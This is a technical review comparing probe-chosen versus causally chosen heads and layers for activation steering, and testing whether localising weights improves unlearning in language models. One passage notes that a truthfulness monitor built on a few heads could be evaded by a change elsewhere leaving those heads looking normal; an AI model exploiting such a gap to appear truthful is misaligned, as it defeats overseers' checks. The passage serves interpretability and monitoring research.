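The training data were 6,560 pairs of a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. Training minimises

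$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the unedited model and $\pi$ the edited one. This raises the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by a set amount, which $\tau$ controls. Without that target, training could keep increasing the odds and damage the model's answers in other ways. As an upper limit, Wang and Veitch also trained the edit on all heads at once.

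At the 16 heads chosen with probes, the trained edit was about as good as the one for all heads. But the same training often worked just as well at the random heads, including sets where ITI's vectors had had no effect, so its success at the probe-chosen heads is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Sixteen heads might give the edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the training on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was as effective as editing all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If those 24 are typical, roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough alone.

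The formula restricts which heads can write to the residual stream, but $a^l$ depends on the outputs of every head in the layer. The strength of an edit "at one head" can therefore depend on the 31 others. A stricter test would calculate the strength of each edit using only the heads it changes. The test also covers only one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Trained interventions and multiple-choice scores

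Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) found in *LoFiT* that the choice of heads can still matter when interventions are trained. They trained a scaling factor for every head, kept the 3% of heads with the largest factors, and then trained a constant vector to add at each one. The table gives accuracy after training vectors at heads chosen in different ways. CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

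| Model and task | Chosen by scaling | Chosen by probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 56.5 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 7B, TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, CLUTRR | 89.7 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, CLUTRR | 89.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 7B, CLUTRR | 86.7 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

The choice of heads mattered a lot for truthfulness in the smaller Llama model but very little for family relationships. Yin and colleagues also tried two other methods, drawing the same number of random heads from each layer and favouring more important layers. Both did worse than choosing heads uniformly at random, which is some evidence that depth does not explain their results.

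Yin and colleagues used a multiple-choice score for TruthfulQA, while Wang and Veitch mainly judged answers that the model wrote. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between their results. On multiple-choice questions, Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for heads chosen with probes. They suggest that those heads could be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. Yin and colleagues' vectors are also constant, so they can compensate less for a poor location than an edit whose strength depends on the input.

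The GCM experiments show a similar effect of training. When the intervention used the difference of average activations, at least one causal ranking significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons. With ReFT, which trains its corrections, the share was 44%.

### A successful edit as proof of location

In Wang and Veitch's single-head test, edits succeeded at about one in five randomly chosen heads. So even if editing the true location always succeeds, a successful edit at one head raises the odds that it is the true location only about fivefold. For sets of 16 heads, the factor is close to one because randomly chosen sets often work too.

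Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring truthfulness through a few heads requires showing that those heads are the only place that controls the behaviour, or at least that they are necessary for it. Editing can't establish this, because it shows only that changing the chosen heads is enough to alter the output. Disabling the heads, as Kadir and Sonntag did, tests whether they are necessary, but it wouldn't rule out a change elsewhere that makes the model untruthful while the monitored heads look normal.

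## Layers where a concept can be read and layers where it can be changed

Steering heads chosen by probe accuracy often worked less well than steering heads chosen by causal measurement. Researchers also choose layers by training a probe at every layer and steering where it is most accurate. This saves compute because it needs no steered runs, but the chosen layer can be far from the best one for steering. It was seven to ten layers away in a test of three models, though only one layer away in one speech model.

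### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed by reading something that only correlates with the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses, and the probe's balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses still reached 0.72. The prompts that derailed the larger model were more ambiguous, and the small model's activations reflected that ambiguity too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the features best aligned with a truth probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones that influenced the model's answers.

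Information can also stay readable after the model stops using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector from which it produces the count. Huang and Chang swapped single vectors between images with different counts, and trained probes to read the count from the same vectors.

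In the middle layers, swapping an object's patch could change the predicted count, even though probes read the count poorly from those patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect, probably because the model had stopped moving information from the patches to the summary vector. Probes also read the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping it there changed nothing, probably because later layers were still writing to it. A readable layer can therefore be a bad place to intervene, because the model has already used the information or will overwrite the change.

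Late layers have a further disadvantage because a change at one layer can affect the output only through the layers after it and the final output step. The number of layers that could respond to a change therefore falls with depth, even though probe accuracy may stay high or keep rising. In a model that handles images and text, *Line of Sight* (2025) found that steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers, and that erasing all of those tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers.

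Changes at late layers can still work if they directly affect the output scores, as with Billa's steering towards particular words. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swapped emotion information between matched recordings in Qwen2-Audio. Swapping the part that lines up with the model's answer options had a larger effect at layers closer to the output, reaching 0.50 on a measure of how far the answer followed the new emotion. Swapping the rest of the readable emotion information had a much smaller effect, which peaked at layer 20 and then weakened.

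Relying on probes can also rule out layers where an intervention would work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports cases in which a function vector, made from activations on prompts that demonstrate a task, steers the model even though the logit lens can't decode the answer.

### Emotion in three omni-modal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares probing and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, audio and images. It uses 375 examples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three kinds of input. Each probe was trained to recognise emotion in one kind of input and tested on another. For Qwen, the probe score at each layer is the average accuracy on text for probes trained on audio and probes trained on images.

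The researchers also built a steering vector at each layer from the difference between emotional and neutral examples. They added it at 12% of the activation's length while the model wrote text, and a separate classifier then estimated the probability that the text expressed the target emotion. Testing all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B took 16,800 generated texts. Steering raised the target probability most at layer 18 for joy (19 percentage points), layer 17 for anger (8 points) and layer 20 for sadness (4 points). It had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three.

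The table gives the best layers for the emotions combined, with relative depth in brackets. The correlation is between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | +0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | +0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | +0.36 |

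Before the cross-model tests, Wang and colleagues defined a mismatch as either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models had peaks at least five layers apart, but none had a correlation below 0.30. Probe accuracy therefore gives some information about where steering works, even though it peaks at the wrong layer.

In Qwen, the distance between the peaks also makes the probe look worse than it is. Probe accuracy first reaches 95% of its maximum at layer 20, the best layer for steering, so choosing the first layer to reach that threshold would have found it. This rule wouldn't work in MiniCPM, where even the probe's peak comes nine layers before the best layer for steering.

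The paper's headline figure is a 26-fold difference between two ways of steering Qwen towards joy. Steering at layer 27 raised the target probability by 0.021, about the same as a random vector did (0.019), while steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549. But this compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though the confidence interval just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so a rule excluding the last few layers would have avoided this failure.

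Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best when the model has represented an emotion but hasn't yet chosen words for it. With the logit lens, the target emotion's name typically entered Qwen's top 50 predictions at layer 23, shortly after the best steering layers. They turn this idea into a rule with two factors:

$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{max} - L - \tau)$$

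The first factor is how far probe accuracy at layer $L$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The second is the number of layers remaining after $L$, minus a required minimum $\tau$. Both constants were fitted to each model's steering results, so the rule can't yet replace a sweep. It gives the best layer for Qwen, layer 20. For Phi-4 it gives layer 16, where the best was 15, and for MiniCPM it gives layer 10, where the best was 19.

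No values of $\theta$ and $\tau$ can move the formula's predicted peak for MiniCPM past layer 10, so the nine-layer miss is unavoidable. After that layer, probe accuracy never rises above its earlier maximum, and the number of remaining layers keeps falling. Wang and colleagues think the formula lacks a third factor, such as a model-specific minimum depth for steering to work.

The recommendation to steer at roughly 0.5 to 0.75 of depth is based on three models, whose best steering layers ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, while their best probe layers ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Three models are weak evidence for this range. If the best steering layer were equally likely to be at any depth, three of them would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM also hardly responded to steering. Steering four layers at once raised its joy score by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that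 includes zero, so its best layer may be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

The results mostly show a gain for joy. When GPT-5.5 judged 150 of Qwen's steered texts for each emotion, the gain was 0.246 for joy but about 0.02 for sadness and anger.

### Speaker groups in speech recognition

Speech recognition models make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. HuBERT-large, for example, had a word error rate of 12.0% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to reduce these gaps by steering one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors. They tested HuBERT-large, Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec2-large, which each have 24 encoder layers.

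How well probe accuracy predicted the best steering layer varied with the model and the attribute. For sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was +0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. In both cases, the steering vector was the difference between group averages. With a vector made from the probe's weights, the Whisper correlation was −0.29, which isn't statistically significant.

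Small effects may partly explain the Whisper result. The gap between men and women was only 0.76 percentage points, and the supported improvements from steering were about 0.24 points or less. Differences between layers may therefore be largely noise, which would push the correlation towards zero. The age gap in HuBERT was 9.9 points, which left more room for improvement. The HuBERT correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.0014), but the test probably overstates the certainty because neighbouring layers give similar results.

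Bourrel and colleagues also show why a change in a probe's output is a poor measure of successful steering. In Wav2Vec2, they steered recordings of male speakers at layer 4 toward the probe's female class, using a vector made from the probe's weights. At the next layer, a probe classified 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8.09% without steering. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, close to the 39.7% without steering, and the error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

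In Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the end of the encoder. Probes there classified 96.5% of men's recordings as female with steering, compared with 5.1% without it, but errors fell by only 0.24 points. The largest improvement in the 22 settings the researchers retested was 0.68 points, for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, where the probe's reading moved much less, from 2.8% to 47.2%. That result comes from only 36 recordings, and the researchers had picked all 22 settings after exploratory tests.

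### Tasks learned from examples

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and apply it to a new word. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies this ability, called in-context learning, using eight simple tasks with five examples per prompt, mainly in the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

From layer 4 onwards, a probe could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last token of the final example. Replacing that activation with an average from prompts for a different task never made the model switch to the other task, whichever layer was changed. Setting the activation to zero at layer 14 also left accuracy at 100%, so accuracy didn't depend on that activation at that layer.

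Replacing many positions at once worked much better. Replacing all the example tokens in word-repetition prompts with activations from capitalisation prompts made the model capitalise the new word in up to 96% of trials. Replacing only the answers in the examples worked in 94% of trials, while replacing only the questions never worked.

The table compares this success rate with probe accuracy at two positions, all in per cent.

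| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the new task | 5 | 15 | 96 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Probe, last example token | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe, first token of new question | 12.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 75 | 75 | 70.8 |

A probe with perfect accuracy at nearly every layer is no help in choosing between them. The task was probably too easy to identify from the last example token, because a capitalised word or a digit reveals much of it. Even at layer 0, the probe was right 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The task was harder to identify from the first token of the new question, but that token had more effect on the model's accuracy. Adding noise there in layers 0 to 14 reduced accuracy by 53–100%, while adding it at the last example token caused no reduction.

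The intervention also had to change nearly all of the answer tokens. On average over three pairs of tasks, replacing 10 of about 19 answer tokens at layer 8 succeeded 10% of the time, and replacing all of them succeeded 90%. Changing one position can therefore fail even at the right layer, because the other examples still indicate the original task.

The 96% figure is for one favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Success depended heavily on the answer format, and adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented it. The best depth was about 30% in all four models tested, but the replications in the other three used only ten trials each. Cheng and Zhang tested only three single positions and didn't include the prompt's final token, where the model starts its answer. Their results therefore don't rule out switching tasks by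 changing one position.

### When a single-layer push fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose both the layer and the steering vector. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale and were about as accurate as probes at any other layer.

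Adding the happiness probe's weights as a steering vector at a single layer didn't change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the shift at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When Bigelow and colleagues steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the shift lasted to the output and the ratings changed.

They attribute the fading to later layers correcting the intervention. A vector made from the difference between average activations did work at a single layer, so the choice of layer was probably not the main problem. A probe is trained to predict the ratings, and its direction may be one that later layers don't use. The probe would then be a poor source of steering vectors even if it had picked a suitable layer. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, likewise found that interventions based on the logit lens worked better than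 those based on probe weights for simple concepts in four language models.

A probe at a later layer can also miss steering that is still affecting the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the changes caused by an early steering vector were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Checking the output as well, as Bigelow and colleagues did, shows whether the steering has faded or the probe can't detect it.

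Even successful steering seems to depend on the added vector staying in place through much of the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting change of its own, the effect would have survived. In all 14 cases tested, the subtraction removed the effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22–24 or later in Qwen and 18–25 or later in Llama.

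Steering at more layers doesn't always work better. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering at all layers instead of one raised the share of responses with the target behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and only from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers for each of two emotions. For joy, 8 pairs had more effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects, but for sadness, 6 pairs had less effect than the best single layer.

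### Choosing between a probe and a depth band

For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, steering about two-thirds of the way through the model would have worked better than steering at the probe's best layer. A fixed depth band can therefore work better than a layer chosen with a probe. But Wang and colleagues found their band by running steering sweeps, which the band is supposed to replace, and it doesn't fit other tasks. Steering to switch tasks worked best about 30% of the way through the model, and Raj's best layers in Llama 2 were all in the first half. A developer with a new model and behaviour would have to steer at a few layers to find out which band applies.

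Probes can sometimes reduce the number of layers to try. In Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe along a single direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15. Intervening had the largest effect at layer 5, but the probe results didn't distinguish that layer from the others in the range. Hundia and colleagues had more success with their measure of how well examples separate along the steering vector, but they considered only layers 10 to 31 because earlier work had found that steering tended to be weak elsewhere. Their results therefore depend on both the measure and the restricted range of layers.

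It is hard to know in advance whether the layers where a probe works best are also the best layers to steer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining it. The models had the same architecture but different training objectives. The best layers for probing and steering were the same in one model and different in the other.

Probes may be even less useful for choosing where to intervene on a single input. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation in a medical language model between a probe's confidence on an input and the effect of steering on that input (r = −0.002). The study used a fixed steering vector, so there could still be a link when the vector adapts to the input.

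Developers who need to both detect and steer a behaviour can choose the layers for each task separately. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* picks the one layer that best detects the behaviour. For steering, it adds each layer's vector in turn, measures the causal effect and chooses the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

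## Unlearning: does it help to target the weights that hold the knowledge?

Many unlearning methods look for the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and update only those, with the aim of removing the knowledge more thoroughly and doing less damage elsewhere. Controlled studies disagree about whether this works. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that updating the true location was no better than updating random weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) found that a method given the true location forgot well and that its effect was often harder to undo. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) found large benefits from one way of localising facts and none from another.

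The studies measured different outcomes. Targeting the weights that hold the knowledge seems to matter little for the balance between forgetting and retention, because an update can suppress knowledge without changing those weights. Targeting may matter more for whether the knowledge comes back after further training, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

### Random weights against three localisation methods

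Lee and colleagues tested whether Hase and colleagues' negative result for editing also held for unlearning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, then tried to make the models unlearn a tenth of it.

They chose which weights to update in units called value vectors, which are the rows of the second matrix in an MLP. The output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

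$$M^\ell = \sum_i m_i^\ell v_i^\ell$$

where $v_i^\ell$ is a value vector and $m_i^\ell$ is how strongly the current input activates it. Three existing localisation methods scored each vector for its relevance to the data to be forgotten. Activations uses the size of each vector's contribution to the output, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients and try to avoid weights that also matter for the retained data. Lee and colleagues updated the top 10% of vectors with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. As a baseline, they updated a random 10%.

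Nearly any method can forget more by damaging the model more, so comparing methods at a single point is misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off using extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only the start of an answer to complete the rest. For example, if it needs the first 3 tokens of a 12-token answer, extraction strength is $1 - 3/12 = 0.75$. They blended the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$ in small steps,

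$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

and plotted retention against forgetting as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect unlearning. They also recorded TOFU's own forgetting score at the point where the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Vectors updated | Llama, area | Llama, forgetting score | OLMo, area | OLMo, forgetting score |
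|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best on both measures in both models. In Llama, its lead over WAGLE in area is smaller than the variation between random sets (a standard deviation of 0.005), so the two are effectively tied on that measure. In OLMo, the differences are much larger than the variation between random sets.

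WAGLE and MemFlex weren't designed to score value vectors, which could have put them at a disadvantage, so Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form, which scores individual weights and updates the top 80%. It still did slightly worse than updating a random 80%, with an area of 0.532 against 0.536. This is a weak test, since two sets that each contain 80% of the weights must overlap heavily. In two further checks, one with 5% of the vectors and one with a different unlearning method, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice but a worse forgetting score.

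### Planting knowledge in known weights

The localisation methods may simply have failed to find the right weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues put the knowledge in weights they had chosen themselves:

1. They trained the model on the retained data only, updating all the weights. The result is what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors across the whole model and trained only those on the data to be forgotten.
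3. They picked another 10% from the remaining vectors.
4. Starting from the model in step 2, they ran unlearning twice, once updating only the vectors that held the knowledge and once updating only the vectors picked in step 3.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. Three of the methods, NPO, DPO and WGA, change the probabilities of answers, while RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's activations. The table shows the area under the trade-off curve.

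| Method | Llama, true location | Llama, elsewhere | OLMo, true location | OLMo, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. Every p-value was above 0.3, including those for the forgetting score. With only five seeds, the tests could miss a real effect, but the differences in area are also small, averaging at most 0.018 for any method and model. A test on invented personal records from another dataset, LUME, gave 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 elsewhere (p = 0.44).

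The formula for the MLP's output suggests why the location mattered so little. Training the planted vectors changes the output on the relevant questions. Other vectors in the same layer can cancel this change if those questions activate them too. A random 10% includes over a thousand vectors in each of Llama's layers, so there are many ways to cancel it.

Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by training the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, layer by layer, instead of training them on the model's answers. Vectors that had never held the knowledge could match those outputs about as well as vectors that had.

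However, unlearning that updates only other vectors leaves the planted vectors unchanged, so it can cancel the knowledge but not erase it. The measures in this study depend on the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish erased knowledge from cancelled knowledge. Further training might disturb the cancellation and bring the knowledge back, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

### Personal data in the weights of LACUNA

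Boglioni and colleagues tested this on OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They invented 1,200 people, each with details such as an email address and a phone number, and divided them into six groups. They stored each group's data in its own random 5% of the weights, spread across both attention and MLP modules. The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers held none of this data.

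They then continued the models' original training on a mix of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Smaller shares of the weights, 1% or 2%, were not enough for the models to memorise the data reliably. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. Three groups contained the people to forget, and three contained the people to retain.

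This design makes it possible to measure localisation precision, which is how well an unlearning method's changes pick out the weights that hold the data. Each weight gets a score $s$ for how much it changed, or for how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. Precision is then the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

$$AUC = P(s_{in} > s_{out}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{in} = s_{out})$$

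Here $s_{in}$ is the score of a randomly chosen weight that holds data to be forgotten, and $s_{out}$ is the score of a randomly chosen weight that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 means that the method's changes are unrelated to where the data is, and 1 means that the weights holding the data always score higher than the others. Boglioni and colleagues tried several scores for each method and reported the highest AUC.

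The table compares three existing methods with an oracle. AlphaEdit edits MLPs in early-to-middle layers, MemFlex updates modules that it selects using gradients, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO that can update the whole model. The oracle changes only the weights that hold the data to be forgotten, raising the model's error on that data and lowering it on the retained data. The results are for email addresses, with the 1B model first and the 7B second. The middle columns show the percentage of answer tokens the model still got right.

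| Method | Precision (AUC) | People to forget | People to retain | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | −1.2 / −1.5 |

Even SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 probably overstates how well it targets the weights that hold the data to be forgotten. The AUC rises to 0.519 when weights that hold data about the retained people also count as correct. If SimNPO changed the weights for both groups equally, the AUC for the forgotten group alone would be about 0.516, close to the reported 0.515. So SimNPO seems to make slightly larger changes to weights that hold personal data, whether or not that data is meant to be forgotten.

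The oracle's precision is high by design, since it can only change the permitted weights. With a score based on the size of the change, its AUC would be 1 if all of those weights had moved. Its AUC of 0.915 is what one would get if about 17% of them hadn't.

MemFlex shows that forgetting doesn't require precise targeting. In the 7B model, it suppressed the email addresses as well as the oracle did, with an AUC of 0.500. It preserved the retained answers less well than the table suggests, because the model assigned them almost no probability even though its top choices were still right.

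### Whether the data comes back

Boglioni and colleagues next trained the unlearned models a little further on records of other people, then counted how many of the forgotten people's details reappeared. Many email addresses reappeared in the models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle. They conclude that precise unlearning is more likely to erase the knowledge than to hide it.

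The results for numerical details support this conclusion less. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, despite its precision of about 0.515. After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. The same people's details also tended to leak with both SimNPO and the oracle, so some records may be hard to remove whichever weights the method changes. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall, but Boglioni and colleagues note that their recovery test may be too weak for the larger model.

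It is also unclear how much of the oracle's advantage comes from knowing the location. The oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective and in the number and location of the weights it may change. Restricting SimNPO to a small random set of weights might also have reduced its 28.8-point loss on MMLU. The comparison lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used, an update with the same objective to an equal number of weights elsewhere.

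The design also makes retention easier for the oracle. Knowledge about the people to forget and the people to retain is stored in separate weights, so the oracle can't directly overwrite what should be kept. Lee and colleagues trained the retained data into all the weights, so even an update at the true location could damage it. Their setup is probably closer to an ordinary model in this respect, since ordinary training doesn't separate the knowledge a developer will later want to remove from the rest.

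### Where the answer appears and where the fact is looked up

Guo and colleagues worked with facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They argue that the usual localisation methods, which they call output tracing, find the wrong components. Causal tracing and attribution patching both measure a component's effect on the final answer, so they tend to favour components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. If unlearning disables only the extraction, the fact is still in the model, and a differently worded question may retrieve it another way.

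They therefore targeted fact lookup, their name for the earlier step in which MLPs add facts about the subject to the residual stream. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that write the answer and then the MLPs that feed them.

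Attribution patching and causal tracing selected quite different weights. For 16 facts from CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the MLP weights involved in extraction but only 9% of those involved in lookup. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball while keeping the other facts. They trained on the direct question and used a multiple-choice version to test whether the unlearning carried over to another format. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

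| Weights updated | Basketball, direct question | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the model seemed to have forgotten everything until the format changed. Fact lookup did far better, but so did updating the whole model without localisation. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so an accuracy of 11% suggests that the model was avoiding the answer "basketball". Output tracing was clearly harmful here. The advantage of fact lookup over no localisation is smaller, at 8.6 points on multiple choice and 1.8 on MMLU.

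Targeting the fact lookup weights had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in those weights gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other set of weights tested.

They also tested recovery by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checking the other half. When causal tracing was used to choose which weights to edit, as much as 63% of the original knowledge came back, compared with about 20% for fact lookup. But their appendix describes updating the whole model, all MLPs, random MLPs or random components as "competitive" with fact lookup on this test. This gap is therefore mostly evidence against causal tracing, and editing random weights seems to be a reasonable alternative.

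The test was also uninformative for the other editing tasks. When the edit had changed the facts about everyone in a sport, retraining restored them completely, whichever editing method had been used. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% for any method.

Guo and colleagues give some evidence about what remains inside the model after editing. Probes in the early layers could still recover nearly every athlete's true sport after edits based on output tracing, but could do so much less often after edits to fact lookup. This is partly expected, because the fact-lookup edits change those same early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, updating random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model gave probe results similar to those from the fact-lookup edits.

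### What each comparison controlled

In a fourth study, *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) found that selecting the right weights does matter. They tested image classifiers, which are very different from language models. For each selection method, they built a random set that matched its number of units in each layer, so depth couldn't explain the difference. They then measured the gap in accuracy on the forgotten images between the resulting model and one trained without those images. The gap was 2.9 points for their own method and 8.6 for its random set. Two earlier methods had gaps of 13.3 and 8.3 points, compared with 18.6 and 13.3 for their random sets. The random sets did slightly less damage to accuracy on new images.

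They reset the selected weights and then trained only on the retained images, which probably explains part of the contrast with Lee and colleagues. Nothing in this training pushed the model to forget, so it couldn't make up for a reset that missed the important weights. Lee and colleagues mostly trained on the unwanted answers themselves, which lets other weights learn to cancel those answers. Training also made the choice of attention heads matter less in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' steering experiments.

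| Study | Location tested | Compared with | Did it test recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Planted in 10% of MLP value vectors | Equal number of other vectors, same training | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Planted in 15% of individual weights, in attention and MLPs | Other unlearning methods | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Early MLPs found by analysis | Traced components, random components, all MLPs, whole model | Yes |
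| Torkzadehmahani and colleagues | Weights in image classifiers found by analysis | Random weights, same number per layer | No |

How well unlearning works may also depend on the kind of unit in which the data is planted. A value vector always writes in one direction, and its neighbours in the layer can write in the same space, so they should be able to cancel its output easily. Boglioni and colleagues planted data in single weights throughout the attention and MLP modules. They also tried planting it in whole heads and MLP neurons, but they report only that the models memorised the data about equally well, so we can't tell whether unlearning would work differently.

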